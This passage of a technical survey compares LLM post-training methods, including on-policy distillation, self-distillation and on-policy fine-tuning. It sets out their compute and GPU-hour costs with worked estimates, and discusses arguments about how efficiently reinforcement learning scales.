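On-policy distillation has spread quickly since Qwen3. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for Qwen's smaller models that handle images. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 among the adopters, but they also found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

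Li and colleagues tried two teachers for the same student, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. It learned nothing from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. They think this is because DeepSeek had trained both distilled models on the same data, so the larger one had nothing new to teach despite its higher score.

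They then used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the 7B model as the teacher. JustRL lost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher. The student copies the teacher's reasoning token by token, and the teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether that will help.

The teacher and student also have to reason in similar ways. Reverse KL gives feedback only on tokens the student writes, so it can't reinforce a way of reasoning that the student never tries. Li and colleagues got much better results when they first fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. That explains why Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab both began with ordinary trace fine-tuning, and why on-policy distillation usually supplements imitation rather than replacing it.

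Even with a suitable teacher, distillation may stop improving the student. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, on-policy distillation improved students quickly, then levelled off or got worse, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. Reinforcement learning was slower but kept improving them. Adding the two losses together didn't prevent the later decline. Wang, Li and colleagues instead keep the reinforcement learning reward and use the teacher only to decide which tokens of a successful rollout get the most credit. They report that this beats both methods.

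### A copy that has read the solution

A developer without a stronger model can turn the student into its own teacher by giving a copy of it extra information. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call this on-policy self-distillation. The student sees only the problem and writes a rollout. A frozen copy of the original model sees the problem and a reference solution, and its prompt asks it to solve the problem again in its own way. It never does so. The program only computes what the copy would predict at each position of the student's rollout, and training minimises

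$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *s* is the solution and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Unlike the copy in DAIL, this one writes none of the training text.

Forward KL, which averages over the tokens the teacher would choose rather than those the student would, worked best as the measure. It raised Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025 after 50 steps, while reverse KL reached 37.5%. Zhao, Xie and colleagues also had to cap the contribution of any single token. Without the cap, style words, such as the connectives between steps, outweighed the mathematics, and training could collapse.

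The method is appealing because it needs little generated text. It used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO runs used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. More than half of the GRPO batches soon had identical rewards within each group, so they provided no training signal.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues tried the same idea on five reasoning models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), and all five got worse. The two papers have three models in common and use the same three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and the same source of training problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the best result from 500 steps in the GRPO column.

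| Model | Zhao, Xie: before | Zhao, Xie: after 100 steps | Zhao, Xie: GRPO | Kaur: before | Kaur: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 42.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 57.8 |

Zhao, Xie and colleagues say that their method matches or beats GRPO, but for the two larger models this holds only if self-distillation, like GRPO, is scored at its best checkpoint. The clear gain is on the smallest model. In Kaur and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the smallest model lost the most, 6.4 points, or 17% of its original score. The smallest loss was 0.8 points, on an OLMo model.

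The results most likely disagree because the studies used different settings for the long trace, which Qwen3 models can produce or skip. Zhao, Xie and colleagues turned it off when the student wrote its training rollouts and on for the tests. Kaur and colleagues left it on for both. When they tried turning it off during training, Qwen3-4B stayed at 59.0%, so training no longer lowered its score but didn't raise it either.

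They trace the damage to the hidden solution. A written solution goes straight to the answer, so the teacher, a copy of the model that has just read one, gives little probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". In one rollout that reached the correct answer, the log-ratio on the word "but" was −12.70, which means the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. The student learns to stop reconsidering, even though it won't have the solution in use.

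A control experiment supports this. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, the student's average score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% if the teacher was not given solutions, but fell to 35.0% if it was. With solutions, the student also wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

The losses appeared when the models could use 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as before training or better. Training rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens, which may have contributed to the losses, but training with the uninformed teacher used the same limit and still helped. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the missing second thoughts caused the lower scores.

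### Fine-tuning on the model's own short answers

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no teacher in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. To get shorter traces from models that already reason well, they began by removing parts of GRPO.

They dropped the penalty for drift, which they consider useful against an unreliable reward model but not when a program can check both correctness and length. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because it exaggerates tiny differences within a group, and stopped subtracting the group's average reward. They set the reward to 1 for a correct response below a fixed length and 0 for everything else. These changes reduce the objective to the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the responses that scored 1. The model writes several responses, a program throws out the wrong and the long ones, the model trains on the rest, and the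 cycle repeats.

On five maths tests, the average token use of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model fell from 10,178 to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7B model's token use fell from 8,199 to 2,454, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. Compared with reinforcement learning, each training step took about half the memory and time, and training converged 70% faster.

This seems surprising given that Arora and Zanette's attempt to fine-tune the same 7B model on its own short correct responses cut its AIME 2024 score to 20.0%. In the new experiment, that score fell only from 54.0% to 52.6%. Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute most of their success to always using responses from the current model or a very recent version of it.

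Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of the model's own unfiltered responses, and the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Any finite sample differs slightly from the model's output distribution, so the first updates shift the model, and from then on the stored responses are off-policy.

This feedback is sparse, however. Every token in a passing response gets the same label, and the model learns nothing from responses that fail. The method can select among responses the model already writes, which is enough to make them shorter, but it can't show where a wrong solution went wrong.

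### Long tasks and agents

A teacher's scores become less useful as a rollout gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off long student rollouts at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the teacher is continuing text quite unlike its own, and its predictions are a poor guide to what should come next.

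Training showed the same pattern. With JustRL as the teacher, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late on. In the longest runs, the instability began at the end of the responses and spread towards the beginning. Length may not be the only cause. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that plain on-policy distillation also collapsed midway through training on Knights & Knaves, a set of logic puzzles, before partly recovering.

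Agents are an obvious use for denser feedback, since a model may take dozens of actions before it learns whether it succeeded. Researchers have proposed many ways of adding self-distillation to reinforcement learning for agents, with a new paper appearing about every two days. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, compared ten of these methods with plain GRPO. In all ten, a copy of the model gets extra information during training, such as a description of a useful skill. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and questions that need a search tool. Testing all eleven methods on every combination of model size and task took 132 training runs and 12,124 GPU-hours.

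Of the ten, only PCSD (54.3) and AgentOPSD (51.3) had a higher average than GRPO (49.7). PCSD beat GRPO in six settings, lost in five and tied in one. ICSD won in seven settings but averaged 44.8, partly because one of its shopping agents ended up completing no purchases. The best method for shopping at all three sizes had an extra term that, as Zhong and colleagues implemented it, didn't depend on the teacher's scores, so something other than good feedback must have produced that gain.

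The additions also made training slower than GRPO in 112 of the 120 comparisons, and in 58 of those the new method also did worse. On the household tasks, AgentOPSD succeeded 68.1% of the time after 100 steps, against 58.1% for GRPO. When Zhong and colleagues gave it only as much training time as GRPO had used, its success rate was 37.6%. Its training was also erratic. One run reached 60%, then stayed at or below 4.3% for six consecutive checks, and finished at 79.3%.

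The exact ranking of the ten methods means little, because each was trained only once per setting and the swings were that large. All ten also use a copy of the model with hidden information as the teacher, rather than a separate, stronger model. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against self-distillation for agents than against the method that Qwen used.

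## What each method costs

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for every method described so far. A language model uses about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter, with 2 used to process the token and about 4 to work backwards through the calculation and find how each parameter should change. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) also counts this backward pass as taking twice the compute of the forward pass.

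### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts, with traces of 10,000 tokens each, and goes through the data once. One trace per prompt makes 100 million tokens, so fine-tuning on traces the developer already has takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} = 4.8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

If a 32-billion-parameter teacher has to generate the traces first, that adds 2 × 32 billion × 100 million, or 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, floating-point operations, which is more than the training itself requires.

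DPO trains on two responses per prompt, and the frozen reference model has to process both. If the developer also has to find the pairs by sampling 16 responses to each prompt, the model generates 1.6 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt generates the same number of tokens but trains on all 16 responses instead of two. The table gives the results in units of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs.

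| Method | Generating | Scoring by another model | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on given traces | – | – | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 32B teacher writes the traces | 6.4 | – | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO on given pairs | – | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| On-policy distillation, one rollout, 32B teacher | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| DPO on pairs picked from 16 samples | 25.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 38.4 |
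| Reinforcement learning, 16 rollouts | 25.6 | – | 76.8 | 102.4 |

Reinforcement learning takes 21 times as many FLOPs as fine-tuning on given traces, but only 2.7 times as many as DPO when the developer has to sample the pairs. On-policy distillation appears to need little compute here because it uses a single rollout. With the four rollouts that Thinking Machines Lab used, it would take 51 units.

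The reinforcement learning row is a low estimate. If training penalizes drift from a reference model, that model must process every rollout, which adds 25.6 units. Many programs also recompute the probabilities of the rollouts before the update, which adds another 25.6 units.

Repeated passes also change the comparison. Three passes over given traces take 14.4 units, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the teacher again. DPO can also compute the reference model's scores once and store them. PriFT does the same for fine-tuning. It runs the original model over the traces once, records a plausibility score for each token, and gives less weight to tokens with low scores. This adds a third to the compute of a single pass, or a sixth to that of two passes, and requires storing only one number per token on disk.

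The rule also leaves out most of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the ones before it, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a model for English and eight Indian languages from the company Gnani.AI. It has 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for any one token, so the rule gives about 20 billion FLOPs per training token. Raj and colleagues count 22.8 billion for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 40.9 billion for sequences of 131,072. Their model has attention in only 6 of its 52 layers. Most models have it in every layer, so the rule's estimate becomes too low at shorter sequence lengths.

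### From FLOPs to GPU-hours

In the worked example, generating the rollouts accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs in reinforcement learning, but in practice it often takes most of the time. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are used per token. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step for the smaller model (81%), and 770 of 889 seconds for the larger one (87%).

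Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, and for each one the GPU must read all the weights it needs from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes. An H100 (a widely used Nvidia processor) takes about 5 milliseconds to read that much, but only about 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. In training, every token of the trace already exists, so the GPU can read the weights and apply them to thousands of tokens at once.

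In Raj and colleagues' last round of fine-tuning, each H200 GPU processed about 7,300 tokens per second. When they ran the finished model on a single H200, it wrote 346 tokens per second for one request and a total of 1,165 for 16 requests at once. With 16 requests, writing a token took about six times as long as training on one, even though it requires only a third of the arithmetic. Serving more requests at once raises the total speed because each reading of the weights serves all of them, but every unfinished response also takes up memory.

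This advantage disappears towards the end of each batch. Rollouts for the 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384, and the update could not start until those finished. If all the rollouts in a batch start together and run at the same speed, each place in the batch is in use only 23% of the time on average.

The longest rollouts can also be the least useful. When Cheng and colleagues tested their model on coding problems before the main stage, 40% of its attempts reached the length limit without producing a program. They doubt a higher limit would have helped, because these attempts looked like runaway reasoning rather than long solutions.

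Generation takes a much smaller share of the time when traces are short. In Cheng and colleagues' first stage, which used school arithmetic and a limit of 4,096 tokens, it took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. After each update, the program had to reactivate the software that generates text and copy the new weights into it, which took 15% of the time for the smaller model and 5% for the larger. Recomputing the probabilities of the rollouts took 16% and 28%, respectively. Checking the answers took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps.

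These delays leave expensive hardware almost idle. The final run of the 30-billion-parameter model produced roughly 210 million tokens in 300 steps. By the rule, generating and training on those tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, about 0.1% of what the run's 16 GPUs could have computed in its 76 hours. By contrast, Raj and colleagues' fine-tuning ran at 31% of its GPUs' peak speed.

Memory requirements can also increase the GPU-hours a run needs. The larger Cantonese model uses fewer parameters per token than the smaller one, so its fine-tuning took less than half as many FLOPs, but it needed 107 GPU-hours instead of 47. All 30 billion of its parameters have to be in memory, so Cheng and colleagues spread the model over 16 GPUs on four machines and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. The two runs also used different software, which makes the comparison less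 exact.

For DPO, the model being trained, its reference copy and the optimiser's state all had to fit in GPU memory at the same time. With 16 GPUs, several ran out of memory. Cheng and colleagues finished the run only because 32 GPUs happened to be free on their university's cluster. The run took 115 GPU-hours for 14,679 preference pairs, more than the model's fine-tuning took.

### Measured costs

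Few projects publish the GPU-hours for each training stage. DeepSeek did so for R1, at a price of $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepScaleR* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a total for a much smaller run, which applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. "B" stands for billions of parameters, and "active" parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Project | Stage | Model | Hardware | GPU-hours |
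|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 8B | 8 H100 | 47 |
| | Fine-tuning | 30B, 3B active | 16 H100 | 107 |
| | DPO | 8B | 4 H100 | 14 |
| | DPO | 30B, 3B active | 32 H100 | 115 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 8B | 4, then 8 H100 | 441 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 30B, 3B active | 8, then 16 H100 | 1,256 |
| Raj and colleagues | Fine-tuning, all retained stages | 32B, 3B active | H200 | about 17,205 |
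| | Reinforcement learning, released run | 32B, 3B active | H200 | 763 |
| Wang, Salzmann and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 100 steps | 1.5B and 8B | 4 H200 | not reported |
| Luo and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.5B | A100 | 3,800 |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning, R1-Zero | 671B, 37B active | 512 H800 | 101,000 |
| | Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 | 671B, 37B active | H800 | 5,000 |
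| | Training R1 | 671B, 37B active | 512 H800 | 41,000 |

Hours on these different processors aren't directly comparable. The A100 is an older chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed, so 3,800 A100 hours are equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100 hours. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly.

In the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours for the two models together, while fine-tuning and DPO took 283, a sixth as much. (An appendix to the paper gives a total of 327 GPU-hours for fine-tuning, DPO and an earlier round of continued pretraining, but the figures for individual runs add up to 283, and the pretraining ran on Google's TPU chips for another 302 hours.) For Qwen's small model, on-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning did.

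The GPU time needed per rollout depends heavily on engineering. R1-Zero's training produced more than five million rollouts in 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 69 GPU-seconds each. The 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model took about 76 GPU-seconds per rollout in its final run, although it uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token. Gnani's model, which is about the same size as the Cantonese one, took about 34. Rollout lengths differ between these projects, but a large laboratory with well-tuned software clearly needs far less GPU time for the same computation than a small team new to this kind of training.

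Luo and colleagues reduced the cost by limiting rollouts to 8,000 tokens at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. They estimate that copying DeepSeek's approach, with a limit of 32,000 tokens from the start, would have taken at least 70,000 A100 hours. Their training cost about $4,500 and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%.

The compute a stage needs also depends on the problems left by earlier stages. Fine-tuning the larger Cantonese model lowered its average score on a set of Hong Kong benchmarks from 74.4 to 61.9, largely because about a quarter of its responses kept repeating the same doubts until they reached the length limit. DPO raised the score to 64.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 73.2. Much of the 1,256 GPU-hours therefore went into repairing damage from fine-tuning, which had taken 107. The final model could reason in Cantonese,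 which the original couldn't do reliably.

PriFT offers some evidence that a little more compute in fine-tuning can replace a lot of compute in later training. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 23.2% on five maths tests after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.2% with the better of PriFT's two weighting schemes. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 42.7% and 47.7% respectively. PriFT's extra step, one pass of the original model over the data, added 16 points, nearly as much as reinforcement learning added to the ordinary version. But the ordinary fine-tuning was unusually poor, since the model had scored 29.9% before it. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues tried reinforcement learning after only two of the competing fine-tuning methods, because more runs would have been too expensive.

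### When fine-tuning costs more

Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than fine-tuning. For Gnani's model, however, fine-tuning took more than 22 times as many GPU-hours as the released reinforcement learning run because it used more text.

The last stage of fine-tuning alone processed 80.5 billion token positions, including padding, which took about 3,000 GPU-hours at the speed Raj and colleagues measured. Only about 18% of these positions contributed to the loss. The GPUs also had to process the rest, which held users' messages, tool output and other text the model shouldn't learn to write. Reinforcement learning lasted 40 steps of 2,048 rollouts each. By the last step, half of the rollouts were shorter than about 2,500 tokens. If that length was typical, the whole run trained on about 0.2 billion tokens, roughly 1/400 of the number of positions in the last stage of fine-tuning.

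However, reinforcement learning still used much more GPU time per token. On the same assumption, it took about 3,700 GPU-hours per billion tokens, while fine-tuning took 37. The true ratio is probably somewhat below 100, because a few very long rollouts would raise the average length above the median. For the larger Cantonese model, reinforcement learning took about 5,700 GPU-hours per billion tokens and fine-tuning about 200, a ratio of nearly 30.

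A developer can expect a token of reinforcement learning to cost dozens of times as much as a token of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning becomes the more expensive stage only when its dataset is larger by a similar factor. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on about half a billion tokens, counting repeats, which is far too few for fine-tuning to be the more expensive stage. Gnani used between 12 and 15 million examples in each of three retained stages because it wanted to teach general assistant behaviour, tool use and eight Indian languages as well as reasoning. A developer who needs only a thousand good traces to shorten responses or teach a safety rule will spend almost nothing on fine-tuning compared with any serious reinforcement learning run.

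Gnani also chose to run reinforcement learning for 40 steps, which was enough because its model had already learned to reason from its fine-tuning data. R1-Zero started from a base model and was trained for 10,400 steps.

### What the headline figures leave out

Cheng and colleagues made four attempts at the main reinforcement learning stage for their larger model. In the first two, the model's choice of words became much less varied, and they stopped both runs early. The third ran out of memory after two steps. These three failed runs took about 775 GPU-hours, which raises the project's total for reinforcement learning from 1,697 to 2,472. The loss of variety was hard to notice because the first attempt reached a higher validation reward than the run they eventually released.

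Gnani's 763 hours cover only the released run. Raj and colleagues state that their table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experiments on the data mixture and the computation used to translate training data. It also excludes an experimental branch that corrected a fault in the released model, which had begun to answer many Indian-language questions in English.

In another experiment, they mixed rewards from a judge model with rewards from a verifier. The model nearly always solved or nearly always failed about 40% of the verifier's problems, so many groups of 16 rollouts got identical rewards. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 rollouts will be correct 85% of the time. The training program discarded 35% to 49% of the verifier's groups and generated replacements, which made each step 2.27 times as slow as with the judge alone. They abandoned the run after 30 steps.

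A developer can avoid such waste by testing the problems first, but this also takes compute. Cheng and colleagues had their larger model attempt 13,225 problems, most of them eight times. It never solved 28% of them and always solved 18%, so leaving these out reduced the rollouts needed for training by 46%. But the test took about 97,000 rollouts, more than it saved in that model's final training run, which used only 57,600. Test rollouts do take less computing time than training rollouts, since the model doesn't learn from them and no update has to wait for the slowest. Later runs can also reuse the results.

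Tuning is another large omission. For continued pretraining, Cheng and colleagues tried eight learning rates on the larger model. Apart from changes they made after failures, they ran each later stage with a single configuration because they couldn't afford to search for a better one. DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU hours for R1 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. It also excludes the training of the base model, which took about 2.8 million GPU hours.

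The cost of data is easy to overlook because someone else has often paid for it. Most of Gnani's English training data came from collections published by Nvidia, which had paid for the teacher models' tokens. The thousands of traces in R1's first stage came from R1-Zero, whose training took 101,000 of DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU hours. A developer who fine-tunes a model on published R1 traces doesn't pay for any of those hours.

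The cost of preference training also includes making the preference pairs. DPO on the smaller Cantonese model took only 14 GPU-hours, but that figure excludes generating and scoring the responses. Cheng and colleagues first generated four responses to each of 60,850 prompts and had a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, score them. From more than 243,000 responses they selected 12,204 pairs, so they used about one response in ten.

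When people write the traces, their labour costs far more than the computation. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 given traces in the worked example would take 4 to 5 GPU-hours on an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, or about $9 at DeepSeek's price. If experts wrote those traces at the $1,000 each that Mendes and colleagues suggest for very hard problems, they would cost $10 million. A developer would be unlikely to buy that many, but even a hundred would cost $100,000.

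Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions, but someone has to build the verifier. Cheng and colleagues wanted to reward their model for following instructions such as writing a certain number of paragraphs. They started from 48 types of instruction that programs could already check in English. They kept 22 unchanged, rewrote 17 for Chinese characters and punctuation, and dropped 9 that made sense only in the Latin alphabet. They then wrote 13 new types, including checks for Cantonese rhymes and four-character idioms. Running these checks takes almost no compute, but writing and testing them takes skilled labour that GPU-hour figures don't include.

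A judge model requires both labour and compute. Raj and colleagues had another model label about 98,000 preference pairs in four Indian languages, then trained a 26-billion-parameter judge on about 263,000 examples. During reinforcement learning, this judge compared responses in pairs. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so the team arranged the responses in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16 comparisons.

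Feedback on individual steps can take more compute than the training it supports. A common way to find where a trace goes wrong is to cut it off at various points, have the model finish it several times from each, and see where the success rate drops. Suppose each trace in the worked example has 20 steps, and the model writes eight continuations from every step, averaging 5,000 tokens. That makes 800,000 tokens per trace, 80 times the trace's length. Doing this for 10,000 traces takes 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs, more than the whole reinforcement learning run. If the developer starts in the middle and keeps halving the range, five points are enough, and the total falls to 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs. But halving works only if the trace has a single decisive mistake, and reasoning models often make errors and then correct them.

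### Spending the compute on a larger model

Training uses compute once, but generating traces uses compute for every question. A 10,000-token trace from an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPs, so answering about 640,000 questions takes as many FLOPs as the reinforcement learning run in the worked example. If that run had made traces 30% shorter, the compute saved would have matched the compute used for the run after about 2.1 million questions. A popular service may answer that many in a day, while a specialised tool inside a company may never do so.

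A larger model that answers without a trace may also use less compute. A 32-billion-parameter model that answers in 500 tokens uses a fifth as many FLOPs as the smaller model with its long trace. The smaller model would have to keep its response to 2,000 tokens to match it.

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested this trade-off by fine-tuning models of several sizes on a teacher's output, some to answer directly and others to write a reasoning trace first. Traces consistently improved scores, and a model that wrote them often matched or beat a much larger one that didn't. But the models that answered directly still gave the best results relative to compute, in both training and inference.

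Training on reasoning traces helped larger models more. On open-ended questions and tasks that depend heavily on reasoning, models that answered directly reached a limit that reasoning models could exceed. A developer with a simple task may do better with a larger model and no traces, but on hard problems a larger model may not be enough. The experiments used only fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether reinforcement learning would change these results.

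## Why both standard methods are hard to scale

A developer with a larger budget can generate more rollouts or collect more traces, but with both methods, each further gain takes more compute or data than the one before. For reinforcement learning, one proposed explanation is that a reward contains very little information.

### How much one reward can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the university's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). The argument has three premises.

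1. A verifier's pass or fail gives the model at most 1 bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss.
2. The model has to write a whole rollout to get that bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem at first and about 23,000 after an update, so Ord takes 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. Agents write far more. OpenAI's o3 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it needed around a million output tokens for each.
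3. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, every token provides some information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in training the model can predict most of the text from context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain.

A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a rollout of a million tokens at most 0.000001. Pretraining yields 30,000 times as much per token as the shorter rollout and 3 million times as much as the longer one. Ord himself gives the reduction in rounder numbers, as between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times.

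Even 1 bit is a best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A rollout's pass-or-fail result provides 1 bit of information on average at a 50% success rate, but only 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, because the result is then almost certain in advance. With a 1% success rate and 10,000-token rollouts, pretraining's advantage in information per token grows to about 370,000 times. Trace fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also provides information at every token, though less than 3 bits if the trace resembles what the student would have written.

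Ord gives several reasons to be cautious about the ratio. It compares the most a model could learn from each kind of training, and a model may learn much less from either. A reward with partial credit can contain more than 1 bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value, because whether an answer was right nearly always matters and the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

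Ord still expects practical effects, mainly on breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that the developer never thought about, while reinforcement learning covers the tasks the developer chose. Some evidence suggests that gains outside those tasks are unreliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems with GRPO. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. This fits Ord's prediction but doesn't show that a lack of information was the cause.

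### Ten thousand times the compute

Ord's second claim rests on published results. In November 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI had released with o1. Each plots AIME scores as compute increases about 100 times. Extra compute at inference, which lets the trained model write longer traces, raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Extra compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. (The rounded scores themselves imply about 4,300 times.)

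A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold, from early o1 to the end of o3's training. Ord also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's results. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but Ord had to assume that its reinforcement learning had also grown tenfold.

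These gains required little extra compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as the training of its base model. But a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had already used as much compute as pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in ability before further scaling required large increases in total compute. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had expected only one.

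In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve that way, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. It considers the 10,000-fold figure weak because Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November version does include a copy of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which supports the 100-fold range, but the points are still few and come from one company.

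Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can steepen the curve. OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning when it was a small part of the training bill. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at much smaller scale, in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

The burden of longer traces may not last either. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the price. Epoch AI puts the general fall at a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models responsible for part of it. Ord's estimate describes the gains from more compute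 with roughly the same recipe, while Epoch AI's objections are mostly about how quickly recipes improve, so both could be right.

There is also a gap between Ord's two claims. He suggests that the lack of information helps explain the shallow slope, but a constant inefficiency can't do that. Suppose a score rises as *a* + *b* log *C* with compute *C*, and a second method needs *k* times as much compute for the same result. Its score is

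$$a + b\log\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log k) + b\log C$$

A constant inefficiency lowers the line without changing its slope. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training, and Ord has agreed that his explanation doesn't quite fit.

Longer rollouts could increase the compute needed for each training step. R1-Zero's rollouts lengthened roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If compute per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as it would with rollouts of constant length. This could explain part of the effect, and it suggests that limiting rollout length would help.

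### Fitting a curve to training runs

Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, wanted to predict the result of a long run from a short one. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems that a program could check. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated rollouts. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each.

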